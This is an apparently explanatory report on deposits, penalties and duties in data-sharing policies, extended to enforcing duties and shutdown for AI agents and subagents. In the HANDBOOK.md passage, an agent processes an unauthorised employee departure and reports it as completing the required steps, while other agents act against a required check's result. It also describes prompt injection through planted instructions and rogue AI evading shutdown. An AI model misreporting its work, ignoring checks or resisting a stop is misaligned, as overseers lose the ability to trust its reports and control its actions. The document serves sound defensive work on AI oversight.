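In the €250,000 example, suppose B has only €100,000. Raising the penalty would have no effect, because B cannot lose more than it has. Its expected loss is 4% of €100,000, or €4,000, and it gains €10,000 by keeping the record. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it has too little money to pay what a court might order. A company set up for a single project, with few assets of its own, may be judgment-proof from the start.

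A deposit solves part of this problem. B pays the money before the release, so A's monitor can check the payment as a provision, and nobody has to collect anything from B after a breach. The deposit works even if B moves its assets or closes down before the audit. But B cannot deposit more than it has or can borrow, so a €100,000 deposit still deters B only if its chance of getting caught is above 10%.

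If B has limited money, A therefore needs measures other than a larger penalty. It can audit B more often than other recipients, or release less valuable data so that B gains less from a breach. It can also ask for a guarantor, such as a parent company or an insurer, that promises to pay if B does not. The guarantor then has a reason to check on B, though B may care less about a loss that falls on someone else.

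The same difficulty can arise inside a large organisation. A government agency can afford a fine, but taxpayers pay it, and the official who decided to keep the record may lose nothing.

Deposits also burden honest recipients. If money costs B 5% a year, locking up €100,000 for the 120 days of the audit scheme costs about €1,640. A neutral third party should probably hold the money, since A would otherwise gain by declaring a breach. The parties also have to agree on when B gets it back. If B gets it back on day 120 and the record turns up on day 200, A can no longer claim the deposit. A permanent restriction, such as never passing the record on, has no natural date for returning it.

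### Duties that the recipient could not perform

A penalty is unfair and useless as a deterrent if the recipient could not have complied. W3C requires that a party with a duty in ODRL be able to perform the action. *On the Modeling and Analysis of Obligations* (Irwin, Yu and Winsborough, 2006) shows how a system could check in advance whether a party will be able to do so.

One approach treats a duty as a contract. The user promises to act within a certain period, and the system guarantees that the user will have the necessary permissions, provided that everyone else performs their own duties. If the system can meet all of these guarantees, it is in an "accountable" state. In that state, whoever first misses a duty is responsible for the failure and its consequences.

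In one published example, Alice has to read a file between times 10 and 20 but does not yet have permission. Bob, who owns the file, has to give her permission between times 5 and 15. If Alice tries at time 12 and Bob plans to act at time 14, she fails although neither has done anything wrong. At her deadline she can certainly read the file unless Bob has neglected his duty, which makes the system "weakly accountable". It would be "strongly accountable" if the same were true throughout her period, as it would be if the period began at 16.

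Irwin and colleagues suggest the strong version for a company with flexible working hours, where the system has no information about when people will be available. The weak version could suit a military base, where everyone is available when the policy requires.

A system also has to decide how far to take unlikely events into account. If it refused every request that might lead to an impossible duty, a chief executive could not edit a file, because the board might dismiss her within the next five minutes. But if it accepted any duty that someone might conceivably perform, a mailroom employee could take on a duty that only the chief executive can carry out, because the employee might be promoted in time. Irwin and colleagues avoid both extremes by considering only the actions that existing duties require. If someone asks to do something else that would make another person's duty impossible,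 the system can refuse the request, or cancel or change the duty.

Irwin and colleagues prove that no program can do this check for every possible system. The check becomes easy if performing a duty never creates further duties, permissions once gained are never lost, and the order of actions makes no difference. A program can then test the weak version by supposing that everyone acts at the last possible moment and checking whether each person could still do so. If any of the three conditions fails, the general problem becomes intractable. Real systems often break these conditions. In the researchers' conference example, a reviewer who submits a review must then join the discussion of the paper. They also describe a more realistic system in which users can lose permissions and the check is still practical, as long as performing a duty never creates further duties.

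In *On the management of user obligations* (2011), which continues this work, users are accountable for failing to perform a duty only if they were authorised to perform it.

Agency A would need a similar check before it penalises B. If the staff account that B uses to delete records expires on day 60, B cannot perform its duty on day 90, and A might have learned this by checking on day 0. The check covers only information in the system, so it would not reveal that B's only database administrator would be ill in the last week.

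A penalty can make a duty impossible to fulfil. Suppose B has to file monthly reports through A's website, and A suspends B's account after a late report. B then can't file the next report, and A's monitor would record a second breach that A caused. An accountable system would have to exempt B from reporting during the suspension, or leave the account open for reporting only.

### Breaches that nobody can repair

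A borrower who pays late can repair the breach by adding interest, which leaves the lender about as well off as if the money had arrived on time. But if the recipient of a citizen's medical record reveals it to a newspaper, no payment can make the readers forget it. The citizen may get some money, but the penalty can protect the secret only by deterring the recipient beforehand.

If B deletes a record on day 100 instead of day 90, the late deletion repairs nearly all the harm when nobody opened the record in between, but not when someone copied it on day 95. A should therefore want B to delete the record even after the breach, but a single fixed penalty gives B no reason to do so once it has paid. A charge for each further day of delay gives B a reason, as does a penalty that A reduces if B deletes the record promptly. In both cases, A again has to find out whether B has really deleted it.

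A provider can use this distinction to decide how far to rely on penalties. The University of Kent's *Enforcing Policy* contrasts "optimistic" enforcement, which relies on audits and penalties, with "pessimistic" enforcement, in which a trusted component checks every action. It recommends optimistic enforcement when trust is high and a violation would do little harm, and pessimistic enforcement when trust is low and a violation would do serious harm. If A would consider no penalty adequate, it may have to keep the record on its own server or refuse to share it.

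### Agents that count penalties when they plan

Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, built a planner that takes penalties into account and can decide to break a rule, whereas most research on software that follows rules tries to make it comply. They wanted this because an agent on a rescue mission may be unable to reach its goal without breaking a minor rule, and because policymakers could use such agents to simulate people who break rules when the penalty is small.

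The policy language AOPL-P extends an existing language for permissions and obligations. Each rule has a label, and a separate statement sets the number of penalty points for breaking it. For example, a car that fails to stop for pedestrians gets three points. For speeding, the points depend on how far the car exceeds the limit. A program translates the policy into logical rules, and a solver searches for plans. Because the rules have labels, the planner can also report which rules a plan breaks.

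The example is a self-driving car in a small grid of streets. An earlier version of the planner had a "risky" mode that ignored the rules and looked only for the shortest plan, so it treated the three plans below as equally good. The points follow from the penalties that Tummala and Inclezan list.

| Plan | Rules broken | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on while pedestrians are crossing, then pass a traffic light | Stop for pedestrians; possibly also the red light | 3, or 6 if the light is red |
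| Enter a "Do not enter" street, then drive at 65 mph where the limit is 45 | No entry; speeding by 20 mph or more | 6 |
| Enter the same street, then drive at 45 mph | No entry | 3 |

A planner that minimises points will no longer choose the second plan. But if the light is green, it will not favour the third plan over the first, although driving at pedestrians is much worse than entering a closed street. Tummala and Inclezan recognised this problem and refined the penalties to prevent harm to people. In tests in two domains, their planner produced better plans than the earlier one, avoided harmful actions, and was sometimes faster.

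As the example shows, an agent that scores every rule on one scale will accept any breach if the alternative scores worse. Rules that should never be broken for a better score therefore have to be kept out of the scoring. The earlier planner's "safe" and "normal" modes treat all rules this way, by excluding every plan that breaks one.

AOPL-P also penalizes the agent at every step where it breaks a rule, whether or not anyone notices, which in the deterrence formula amounts to a 100% chance of getting caught. A recipient that planned in its own interest would multiply each penalty by its real chance of getting caught, so at 4%, a three-point penalty would count as 0.12 points.

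A policy author could use such a planner to test a draft before anyone agrees to it. In W3C's example, a party that fails to delete a document must pay €10. A planner that only minimised its costs would keep the document whenever deleting it cost more than €10, even though the policy requires both the payment and the deletion.

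## Obligations placed on AI agents and their subagents

Tummala and Inclezan's planner works from formal rules, but most AI agents are language models that get their rules as text. They may misread a rule, lose track of it during a long task, or follow a malicious instruction on a web page instead, so engineers often add a check outside the model.

### A policy check at every tool call

A language model acts through tools by writing structured requests, such as "send this email to this address", which ordinary software carries out. AgenticRei, the prototype by Joshi and colleagues, checks each request before that happens. It reduces each tool call, and each message to another agent, to the actor, the action and its target. A policy engine compares these with its rules and returns "permit" or "prohibit", or denies the request by default if no rule applies or something goes wrong. The model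 has no part in the decision, so an attacker who tricks it into requesting a forbidden action still cannot get that action carried out.

Some rules depend on what happened earlier, possibly in another agent. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a tool that records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with an arrow from each event to the later events it may have influenced. Suppose an agent reads an outside document containing hidden instructions, opens a confidential file, then tries to email someone outside the organisation. The graph links the email to both the document and the file, and a rule denies any outside email with that combination. Because the graph includes messages between agents, the rule can still apply if one agent reads the document and another writes the email.

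FORGE's rules can only allow or deny an action that an agent is about to take. One rule denies a call to a protected service unless an approval exists, which makes the approval a provision. Like any monitor that can only refuse, such a check can block an installation, but if an agent installs a program and then stops without sending the notice it owes, there is no further request to refuse.

### Installing software and notifying the security officer

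AgenticRei also keeps track of duties. In one of its example policies, an agent may install software on a managed machine but must then notify the chief information security officer.

| What happens | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| The agent asks to install a program | The model |
| The policy engine permits the installation | Software |
| The system registers the duty to notify, with a deadline | Software |
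| The installation runs, and the agent receives the text of the duty with the result | Software |
| The agent sends the notice | The model |
| If nobody has discharged the duty by the deadline, the system raises an alert | Software |

The system always registers the duty because that step does not involve the model, but the notice depends on the model. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this difference and follow up the notice with the deadline and a later audit, as organisations do with their staff.

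They describe the permission as conditional on the agent accepting the duty, but in their procedure the agent receives the text of the duty only after the installation has run. Hilty and colleagues' monitor requests acceptance before it releases anything. A language model's acceptance would be weak evidence of what it will do later, but requesting it would at least show the model the duty before it acts.

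Joshi and colleagues argue that existing policy languages cannot express this arrangement. Rego and Cedar, which production systems use, have no construct for a duty. If an agent must log each access within 60 seconds, the policy writer has to create a separate rule that checks for the log entry and connect it to the access rule by hand. XACML has obligations and ODRL has duties, but neither language provides a way to track them over time. The researchers know of no production engine that attaches a duty to a permission as AgenticRei does.

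The comparison is fair about tracking, but XACML has an advantage in this example. Its enforcement point would send the notice itself, or refuse the installation if it could not, while AgenticRei relies on the least predictable part of the system to send it.

AgenticRei can also waive a duty. In a banking example, an agent that makes a large payment has to file a report with the US Treasury's financial crime agency within 15 days, unless the customer belongs to an exempt class. Without the waiver, the system would raise alerts about missing reports that were not required.

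In preliminary measurements on one computer, each decision took under 10 milliseconds, including the search for any attached duties. Communication between programs took most of that time, and the query itself took less than a millisecond.

The researchers leave open what should count as proof that an agent has fulfilled a duty, but they propose signed receipts. The security officer's system would sign a statement that the notice had arrived, and AgenticRei would store the statement with the duty. A single query could then list every duty from the past month with its deadline and receipt. This suits a notice, because the party that signs has seen it arrive, but it would not suit Agency B's deletion. The prototype does not yet check real signatures.

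### Refusing to accept unfinished work

*TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracks duties to decide whether a task is complete. Before the agent reads any outside content, the system turns the user's request into a contract that sets out the actions the agent may take, the steps it must take, the evidence that may fill in missing details, and how to verify the results. For example, a user asks an agent to find out who owns a project and send that person a report. The agent has to look up the recipient, but the contract already fixes the file and the action, so a planted instruction in the search results cannot add a second email.

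An obligation ledger records which required steps are outstanding. After each action, the system compares the tool, arguments and result with what it authorised, and updates the ledger. When the agent says it has finished, a final check accepts this only if the system has verified every required step. In two standard sets of attacks, with 949 and 400 cases, no attack succeeded, and the agents still completed the user's task in 77% and 83% of cases. These figures measure resistance to attackers more than how reliably agents fulfil their obligations.

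The final check turns each duty into a provision, a condition the agent must meet before it can finish. This helps when an agent has forgotten a step, because it learns that its work is incomplete. If the agent crashes or gives up, a report it was obliged to send remains unsent, but the user is not told that it was sent. The check also cannot cover a duty that falls due after the agent has finished.

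| System | What it tracks | If the agent leaves a duty undone |
|---|---|---|
| AgenticRei | Duties attached to permitted actions, with deadlines | It raises an alert after the deadline |
| TraceGrant | Steps that the user's request requires | It rejects the claim that the task is complete |
| FORGE | Which earlier events may have influenced an action | Nothing, unless a later action depends on the duty |

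### Obligations that are really provisions

Some recent work on monitoring agents uses "obligation" for a condition that must hold before an action. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) defines five "obligations", which Hilty and colleagues would call provisions. Each requires an earlier approval for a type of risky action, such as deleting something or paying someone. Using these rules on recorded agent runs, the monitor MonPoly flagged 70.1% of successful attacks in one collection but also 29.3% of ordinary runs. The recordings rarely included approvals, so the rules flagged nearly every risky action, approved or not. The recordings also had no timestamps, so they could not be used to test a duty with a deadline.

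Writing a duty as a condition on an action can change what it requires. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated agent that organises medical evacuations under a standing order to evacuate urgent casualties within an hour. The paper's formal rule permits a launch for an urgent casualty only if the casualty event occurred within the past hour. An agent that never launches a flight satisfies this rule. Read literally, the rule also blocks a flight in the 61st minute, when the casualty still needs it.

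### Performing the duty in software

The software that installs a program already has the program's name, the machine and the time, so it can send the notice to the security officer itself, without relying on the model to do so. This remedy, causing the required event, is easier to apply here than it was for Agency A because an agent's operator usually runs the software around the agent.

*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) gives a code pattern for logging in which a wrapper around each tool writes an entry before and after each call, and another if the call fails. The entries need enough detail to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes logs that record a database call but omit the query and the data returned, so an auditor knows the call took place but not what it did.

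A wrapper works only for calls it recognises. If an agent has a general command line as well as an installation tool, it can install a program by typing a command, without triggering a notice. The operator has to remove that route or monitor it.

The model should remain responsible for duties that need judgement, such as explaining in a notice why an installation was necessary, or reporting anything suspicious in the security logs it reads. The software can check that a report exists, but the model has to decide what belongs in it.

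Some duties arise only from the way an agent chooses to work, so nobody can write a wrapper for them in advance. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that decrypts a backup into a temporary file to recover missing invoices. The agent then has to delete the file, because other users of the machine could read it.

### Required steps and prohibitions in experiments

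Feng and colleagues compared how often coding agents omit a necessary safety step with how often they do something forbidden. They examined runs in which the agent's code worked, and had another language model classify the causes of each safety failure.

| Model | Runs with a necessary step undone | Runs with a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 56.92% | 30.00% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45.60% | 33.52% |

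A run can count in both columns. The study also uses "obligation" broadly. In one run, an agent added a "Remember me" option to a program's login page but did not make the server reject expired sessions. Rejecting them is necessary to do the job safely, but nobody had agreed on it as a condition, so the figures combine neglected duties with ordinary poor engineering.

A customer service test in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to a stated duty. When a customer declined an extension and asked for a refund, the agent had to offer a service credit before paying the refund. The test compared three set-ups, including the paper's own system, SKILDER, which limits access to tools by role. The agents retrieved the policy in every run, and no software enforced the order of the steps.

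| Set-up | Offered the credit | Paid no refund before the customer declined the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 20 of 30 runs | 29 of 30 runs |
| Multi-agent | 14 of 30 runs | 26 of 30 runs |
| SKILDER | 20 of 30 runs | 30 of 30 runs |

Overall, the agents made the offer in 60% of runs and kept the restriction in 94%. In most runs without an offer, they had not paid a refund either. Stopping early leaves an agent's remaining duties undone but breaks no restriction, so part of this gap would appear even if agents understood both kinds of rule equally well.

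Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave three models more than 8,000 prompts that combined a formatting rule with other work, such as maths problems. Compliance with prohibitions, such as a ban on certain words, barely fell. Compliance fell most for rules about the end of a reply, and in one model it dropped by 50 percentage points for an instruction to finish with a set phrase. The individual figures are rough because there were only six prompts for each type of rule. Mittal suggests that a model can apply a prohibition at every word it writes, but has to produce the closing phrase only after hundreds of words on something else.

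*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) found that models increasingly broke prohibitions as sessions went on but kept following requirements. The study ran 4,416 simulated debugging sessions with 12 models, each given eight formatting rules near the start. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but it included a required incident number every time. Of the four models with detailed data, two others also had trouble with the bullet-point ban, while the fourth, Gemma 4, kept almost every rule throughout.

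The timing of the required act probably explains much of the disagreement. Every reply had to include the incident number, so the model could have copied it from its own earlier replies, and Gamage accepts that the experiment cannot rule this out. The same study also required each reply to end with a set phrase. In trials without extra tools, Qwen 3.5 included the phrase only 23% to 47% of the time, although it always began its replies with the required word. A notice required after an installation is more like the closing phrase than the incident number, because it is due once, after other work. Neither study tested duties of that kind directly.

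*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests agents on deferred tasks. At each of 80 steps in a simulated week, the agent chooses an everyday activity and decides whether any earlier task is now due, such as taking medicine at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opens. The score combines missed tasks and false alarms. Averaged over eight models, a single agent scored 60.0% and the best of eight set-ups scored 65.1%.

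Tasks announced on one day and due on a later day were harder. Single agents succeeded in 25 of 56 attempts (44.6%), while a coordinating agent with three subagents succeeded in six of 56 (10.7%). There were only seven such tasks, each tried by eight models. The coordinators checked the simulated clock, email and other sources far more often than single agents did, but still failed to act on what they had been asked to do days earlier. The models are older than today's best, which may do better.

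An agent can miss a duty even when it can still recall the relevant information. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on conversations in which a user mentions a fact early on, such as that a cello is in the trunk of a taxi, and later announces their arrival. When asked about the fact directly, leading models recalled it about 98% of the time, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Without being asked, GPT-4.1 gave the necessary reminder in 73% of short conversations and 51% of those with 40,000 tokens.

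GPT-5.2 with high reasoning scored 98% and 93%. But when the user had already dealt with the problem, it correctly stayed silent only 44% of the time in short conversations. Such an agent would reliably notify the security officer, but it would also send notices about cancelled installations.

### When reminders work

If the model still has the information, a reminder at the right moment should help. Mittal stated the formatting rule prominently and repeated it in one sentence at the end of the prompt, and compliance rose to 90–100% in most conditions. General reminders are less useful. Liu and Gabriel prompted their agents every 30 simulated minutes to consider checking for new information. The agents caught more of the tasks whose details had changed, but their mistimed actions rose from 199 to 489.

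Software can instead keep the list of duties and present each one when it falls due. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026) describes such a store for deferred tasks. Small models using it scored higher on Liu and Gabriel's test than large models had in published results.

An agent can be reminded of a duty only if someone has identified it. Feng and colleagues tested whether models could find undone safety steps by reading the record of an agent's run. The best of 14 existing models found 49% of them, and three models built specifically to guard agents found at most 6%. A model the researchers trained for this task found 58%. They then used its findings to remind a coding agent when it first tried to finish. With these reminders, the agent completed 28 of 186 tasks both correctly and safely (15.1%), up from 12 (6.5%).

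### Duties lost at handovers

A duty also has to reach the agent that is supposed to perform it. Hu (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, distinguishes subagents that inherit the parent's whole conversation from those that start with only their instructions. A subagent of the second kind has only the duties that the parent wrote down. In the experiments of *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), the parent could forward a task unchanged, or split it up, reword it or leave out context, and the subagent saw only the result. If a user asks an agent to install a program and notify the security officer, and the agent passes on only "install this program", the subagent can complete its task without the officer being notified.

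An agent can also lose an obligation when a conversation gets too long and the system replaces the earlier part with a summary, as many systems do. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) measured how often a model still followed side instructions after this. The model complied in 31.8% of cases when it had only the summary, 73.4% when it had the full conversation, and 99.7% when the researchers repeated the instruction after the summary.

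*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reproduces a note that the agent framework Hermes places before each summary. It instructs the model not to fulfil requests mentioned in the summary because "they were already addressed". This presumably stops the agent from doing the same work twice. But if the summary mentions the notice to the security officer and the agent hasn't sent it yet, the note instructs the agent to ignore it.

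Small losses add up along a chain. Suppose that three handovers separate a user from the last subagent, and that each one preserves a given duty 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the duty arrives is

$$0.95^3 \approx 0.86$$

So about 86 of every 100 duties reach the last subagent. If a task has five duties, all five arrive only about 46% of the time, since $0.95^{15} \approx 0.46$. If the last subagent performs two thirds of the duties it receives, as the flat set-up did in the customer service test, it performs about 57% of the original duties.

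The 95% rate and the independence of losses at each step are both assumptions. If agents always drop only the same badly worded 5% of duties, 95% survive the whole chain. But a summary like the one in the compaction experiment could lose far more than 5% at a single step.

Limits on permissions can be passed on without this loss because software carries them. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that passes an agent's scope and budget on to its subagents and can only narrow them, so the parent cannot widen a subagent's access by forgetting to mention a limit. Software could attach a list of duties to each handover in the same way.

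Duties need more care than restrictions, however. A parent can copy a restriction such as "do not contact outside addresses" to all ten of its subagents, and each can follow it independently. If it copies "notify the security officer" to all ten, the officer may get ten notices, or none if each subagent leaves the task to the others. The list therefore has to name one agent for each duty. It also has to stay up to date, since a subagent that inherits an old list might repeat a duty that another agent has already performed. Designers can also shorten the chain of delegation. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a system for long research tasks, subagents lack the tool for starting further agents, so the chain has only one level.

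### What a parent agent can see

SearchSwarm's main agent sends a subagent a brief and gets back a condensed report, but cannot observe the steps in between. This is deliberate, because a full record of every subagent's work would fill the main agent's limited memory. A parent agent can therefore have as little information about a subagent on the same computer as Agency A has about Agency B.

A subagent's report to its parent is poor evidence that it performed its duties. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a test of whether agents follow long policy documents, found that an agent's account of its own work was the least reliable part of the record. In one run, an agent processed an employee's departure without authorisation and then described this as completing the required steps. In other runs, agents ran a check that the policy required and then acted against its result. A parent agent told only that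 the check was done would have no reason to suspect a problem.

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the final state of a system does not show whether an agent followed the correct procedure. Its tests, built from procedure manuals, therefore examine the sequence of tool calls. The software that runs the subagents usually has this sequence, so it can check the listed duties and tell the parent agent which are outstanding.

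| Subagent's duty | What the parent can check with the software's help | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the security officer | Whether the officer's system has signed a receipt | Errors in what the notice describes |
| Delete a temporary file | Whether the file is still there | A copy elsewhere, or its contents in the subagent's conversation |
| Report findings by 17:00 | Whether the report arrived on time | Whether the subagent did the work it describes |

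To check on duties that nobody has listed, the parent agent would have to read the whole record, which is expensive and which models do badly. Across the five models that Feng and colleagues tested, the models found 43% of undone steps when at most four actions followed the point where the earliest duty arose, but only 25% when more than 16 did. They found 58% when there was a single undone step and 24% when there were five.

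If another company runs the subagent, the parent usually receives only messages. The parent can ask for signed receipts, but it cannot search the other company's files or read its logs without permission, so it would have to negotiate audits or deposits in advance, as Agency A does with B.

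## Shutting down on request as an obligation

An operator may need a subagent to stop at any moment, because the task has changed or because the subagent is doing damage. The duty to stop on request has the same structure as the duty to delete on request, so it also needs a deadline. With one step per second and a deadline of 30 seconds, the rule for a parent $P$ and its subagent $S$ is

$$@_S[G(\mathrm{rcv}(P,\mathrm{stop}) \Rightarrow F^{\leq 30}\,\mathrm{halt})]$$

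where $\mathrm{halt}$ means that the subagent's program ends.

In one respect stopping is easier to enforce than deleting. Agency B breaks the 90-day rule by doing nothing, but a subagent that does nothing has, for most purposes, stopped. It breaks the duty by carrying on. The operator can therefore restate most of the duty as a restriction:

$$@_S[G(\mathrm{rcv}(P,\mathrm{stop}) \Rightarrow X^{30}\,G\,\neg\mathrm{act})]$$

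Here $\mathrm{act}$ stands for any tool call, message or start of another agent, so the subagent may do none of these starting 30 seconds after the request. As in the login policy of Basin and colleagues, the breach is now an action instead of a clock tick. A monitor that can only refuse actions can enforce this rule if all of the subagent's actions pass through it. It can start refusing them even if the request never reaches the subagent.

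When the monitor cuts off a subagent, it enforces only part of the duty to shut down. The subagent can keep computing, which costs money. It may also have left a file half written or a payment half made, and fixing either requires further action. How much of the duty an operator can enforce depends on where the subagent runs and what it has started.

### Stopping a subagent on the operator's own machine

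An operator that runs the program carrying out the model's tool calls can end that program regardless of the model's reply, so stopping is causable.

Engineers usually shut a program down in two steps. The operating system first delivers a signal requesting that the program exit. On Linux this is SIGTERM, which the program can respond to by saving its work, or ignore. After a grace period, the operator sends SIGKILL, which the program cannot intercept, and the operating system ends it. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines, waits 30 seconds between the two signals by default.

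Like last-moment deletion by a proactive monitor, the grace period gives the program a chance to comply by itself before the software acts. It also gives a malfunctioning subagent time to do more harm. A subagent that deletes 50 files a second could delete 1,500 in 30 seconds. An operator can avoid most of this harm by refusing all tool calls during the grace period except those for saving work and closing connections.

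Some toolkits do not force a tool to stop. In the Ruby toolkit for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to tools, long-running tools have to check a cancellation marker at intervals and exit by themselves. If a tool's author forgot to add the check, the tool keeps running until it finishes.

### Asking another operator to stop a subagent

If another company runs the subagent, the request to stop is only a message. In a task manager for autonomous systems from the US defence company Anduril, *CancelTask* immediately ends a task that the system has not yet sent to an agent. Once an agent has the task, the system forwards the request, and the agent decides whether it can cancel. If it can't, it has to return an error with the reason. The system can therefore stop a task by withholding permission only until it sends the task to an agent, after which it depends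 on the agent to fulfil an obligation.

Two standards now cover much of the traffic between agents and outside services. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* governs how agents from different companies give each other tasks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has rules for cancelling ordinary requests and an extension for long-running work, set out in *Tasks*. In both standards, the "client" asks for the work and the "server" does it.

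| | A2A task | MCP task | Ordinary MCP request |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the server does on a request to cancel | Attempts to cancel | Acknowledges the request, then decides whether and when to stop | Should stop, but may ignore the request if it cannot cancel the work |
| What the client receives | The task's updated state, or an error | An empty acknowledgement | Nothing |
| Guarantee that the work stops | None | None | None |

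The MCP extension is the most explicit that cancelling is "cooperative" and that a server "is not obligated to actually stop the work". After the server acknowledges the request, the task's status may remain "working", and it may end as "completed" if the work finished first. The client may delete its record of the task as soon as it has sent the request, which is convenient when nothing depends on the result. In an emergency, however, the client would lose the ID it needs to check whether the task has ended.

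When a client cancels an ordinary MCP request, it cannot tell whether the server complied or ignored the message, because the server does not have to reply in either case. A2A is more useful because the client sees the task's state. But the server reports that state itself, and A2A is meant for agents that do not reveal their internal workings to each other. Google Cloud's *Method* documentation for a later endpoint says only that, "if supported", the client should expect no more updates about a cancelled task, but a task that is still running without reporting also produces no updates.

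Most of these gaps exist for practical reasons. A task may finish before the request arrives, and some work cannot stop partway. Even if the standards required every server to stop, the client would still have to rely on the server's report that it had stopped.

MCP has one rule that works like a lease. When a client uses ordinary requests over the web, the server must treat a closed connection as a cancellation. A client that crashes therefore cancels its requests without sending anything. Under MCP, clients should also set a maximum waiting time that progress reports cannot extend. Long-running tasks lose the protection of the connection rule because they are designed to continue without an open connection. A task can have a time limit, but when it passes, the server may discard the task or mark it as failed without stopping the work.

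The requester can still control what belongs to it. It can deny the subagent further access to its database, cancel the subagent's credentials, and stop paying. It may also be able to claim a penalty from the company that runs the subagent, although the subagent itself has nothing to lose.

Governments can also struggle to enforce a shutdown. According to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully and quickly cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. Unless the firms involved acted voluntarily, officials would have to go through the courts. They might also have trouble finding the hardware, and backup power could keep it running, as it did for data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events.

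### Reaching everything the subagent started

A subagent may have started other agents, and those may have started more. If $D$ is the set of everything that the subagent has started, directly or through others, the whole duty is

$$\forall x \in D:\ \mathrm{halted}(x)$$

The claim that nothing is still running has the same logical form as "no copy of the record remains", so a search that finds nothing does not prove it.

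A running agent is easier to deal with than a forgotten copy. A copy on a memory stick in a drawer lasts without any resources, but an agent needs a machine, a model to call and usually some credentials, and someone can withdraw each of these. A scheduled job is more like the memory stick, because it uses nothing until it runs.

On one machine, the operating system can carry out much of a shutdown. Ending a program on Linux does not by itself end the programs it started. However, an operator can run a subagent in a container, an isolated environment that also holds everything the subagent starts there, and end the whole container at once. This does not stop agents on other machines or jobs in a scheduler outside the container.

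To shut down agents and jobs on request, the operator needs a register that lists each one with its location, its ID and whatever started it. The register works best if the software refuses to start anything without an entry. The entry is then a provision, a condition the monitor checks before each start. Writing the entry before starting the agent is also safer. If the software crashes between the two steps, the register lists an agent that may not exist, and a request to stop it does no harm. In the reverse order, a crash could leave an agent running unrecorded.

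Outside services complicate this because in MCP the server creates the task's ID. Before sending a request, the client can record only that it is about to ask a particular server for work, then add the ID when the server returns it. MCP advises clients to save these IDs in persistent storage so that they survive a restart.

Until this year, a client that had lost its task IDs could ask the server for a list of tasks. The Model Context Protocol (2026) lists the removal of that method among the changes in its July revision. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that MCP no longer keeps sessions, so there was no longer a natural way to tie a task to its client. The three remaining methods, for checking, updating and cancelling a task, all require its ID.

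A2A has a method for listing tasks, but it returns only the tasks visible to the client that requests the list. If a remote agent has passed part of the work to a third company, that task belongs to the remote agent and normally won't appear in the list. The list comes in pages of 50 tasks by default, so an operator that reads only the first page can miss some of its own tasks.

### A stop that has to reach three agents

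Suppose a firm is moving 100,000 customer records to a new database. A parent agent plans the work, and its subagent, the copier, moves the records in batches. The copier has started a checker, which another company runs, to compare the old and new records. It has also scheduled a job to delete the old database at 02:00. The firm allows a 30-second grace period, and its credential service gives the checker access for 15 minutes at a time. The checker last renewed its access at 13:54.

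| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The firm orders a stop. Its software refuses all new agents, jobs and renewals, and signals the parent and the copier |
| 14:00:01 | The software finds the checker and the 02:00 job in the register, asks the other company to cancel the checker, and removes the job |
| 14:00:02 | The other company acknowledges, but the checker's status is still "working" |
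| 14:00:03 | The parent saves its notes and stops |
| 14:00:30 | The copier is still in the middle of a batch, and the software ends its container |
| 14:09:00 | The checker's credential expires, so it can no longer read either database |

The two agents on the firm's own machines stop within 30 seconds. The checker loses its access after nine minutes, though this could take up to 15. It may still be running on the other company's computers, where it can keep working on whatever it has already read.

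The software first blocks new starts. Otherwise the copier could start a second checker while the software was still going through the register, and that checker would not be on the list.

Without a register, only the copier's notes contain the checker's ID and the scheduled job. When the software shuts down the copier, nobody can cancel the checker, which keeps its access until 14:09, or longer if renewals continue. At 02:00 the job deletes the old database. If the copier had copied only 60,000 records, the other 40,000 are lost.

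Leases also cover the case in which nobody is able to order a stop. Suppose each agent renews a 15-minute lease for the agent it started, and the parent crashes at 14:00, just after it renewed the copier's lease until 14:15. The copier can renew the checker's lease just before its own runs out, so the checker can continue until almost 14:30. With $n$ such leases of length $L$ in a chain, the longest delay is

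$$T_{\max} = n \times L$$

A chain of four would take up to an hour to end. The firm can prevent this by never letting a lease outlast that of the agent that granted it. The checker's access then also ends at 14:15, however long the chain is.

### What forced termination leaves undone

At 14:00:30 the copier has stopped, but it may have left the data inconsistent. If it was writing one batch to one database, the database will normally undo the incomplete change. If it had added a customer to the new system but not yet marked them as moved in the old one, the customer now exists in both. Neither database is faulty, so neither will correct the duplication. Someone has to notice it and decide which entry to keep.

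Forced termination also prevents the subagent from performing its other duties. If the copier had to notify the security officer or delete a temporary file containing customer records, it can no longer do so. The firm's software or another agent has to take over these duties, which requires a list of them outside the copier. The subagent may also have had no chance to record what it had found, such as that batch 61 contained corrupted records.

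Stopping the subagent cannot undo what it has already caused, such as an email a customer has received or an order a supplier has shipped. The firm can compensate by apologising or paying to return the goods, but these actions are not part of stopping.

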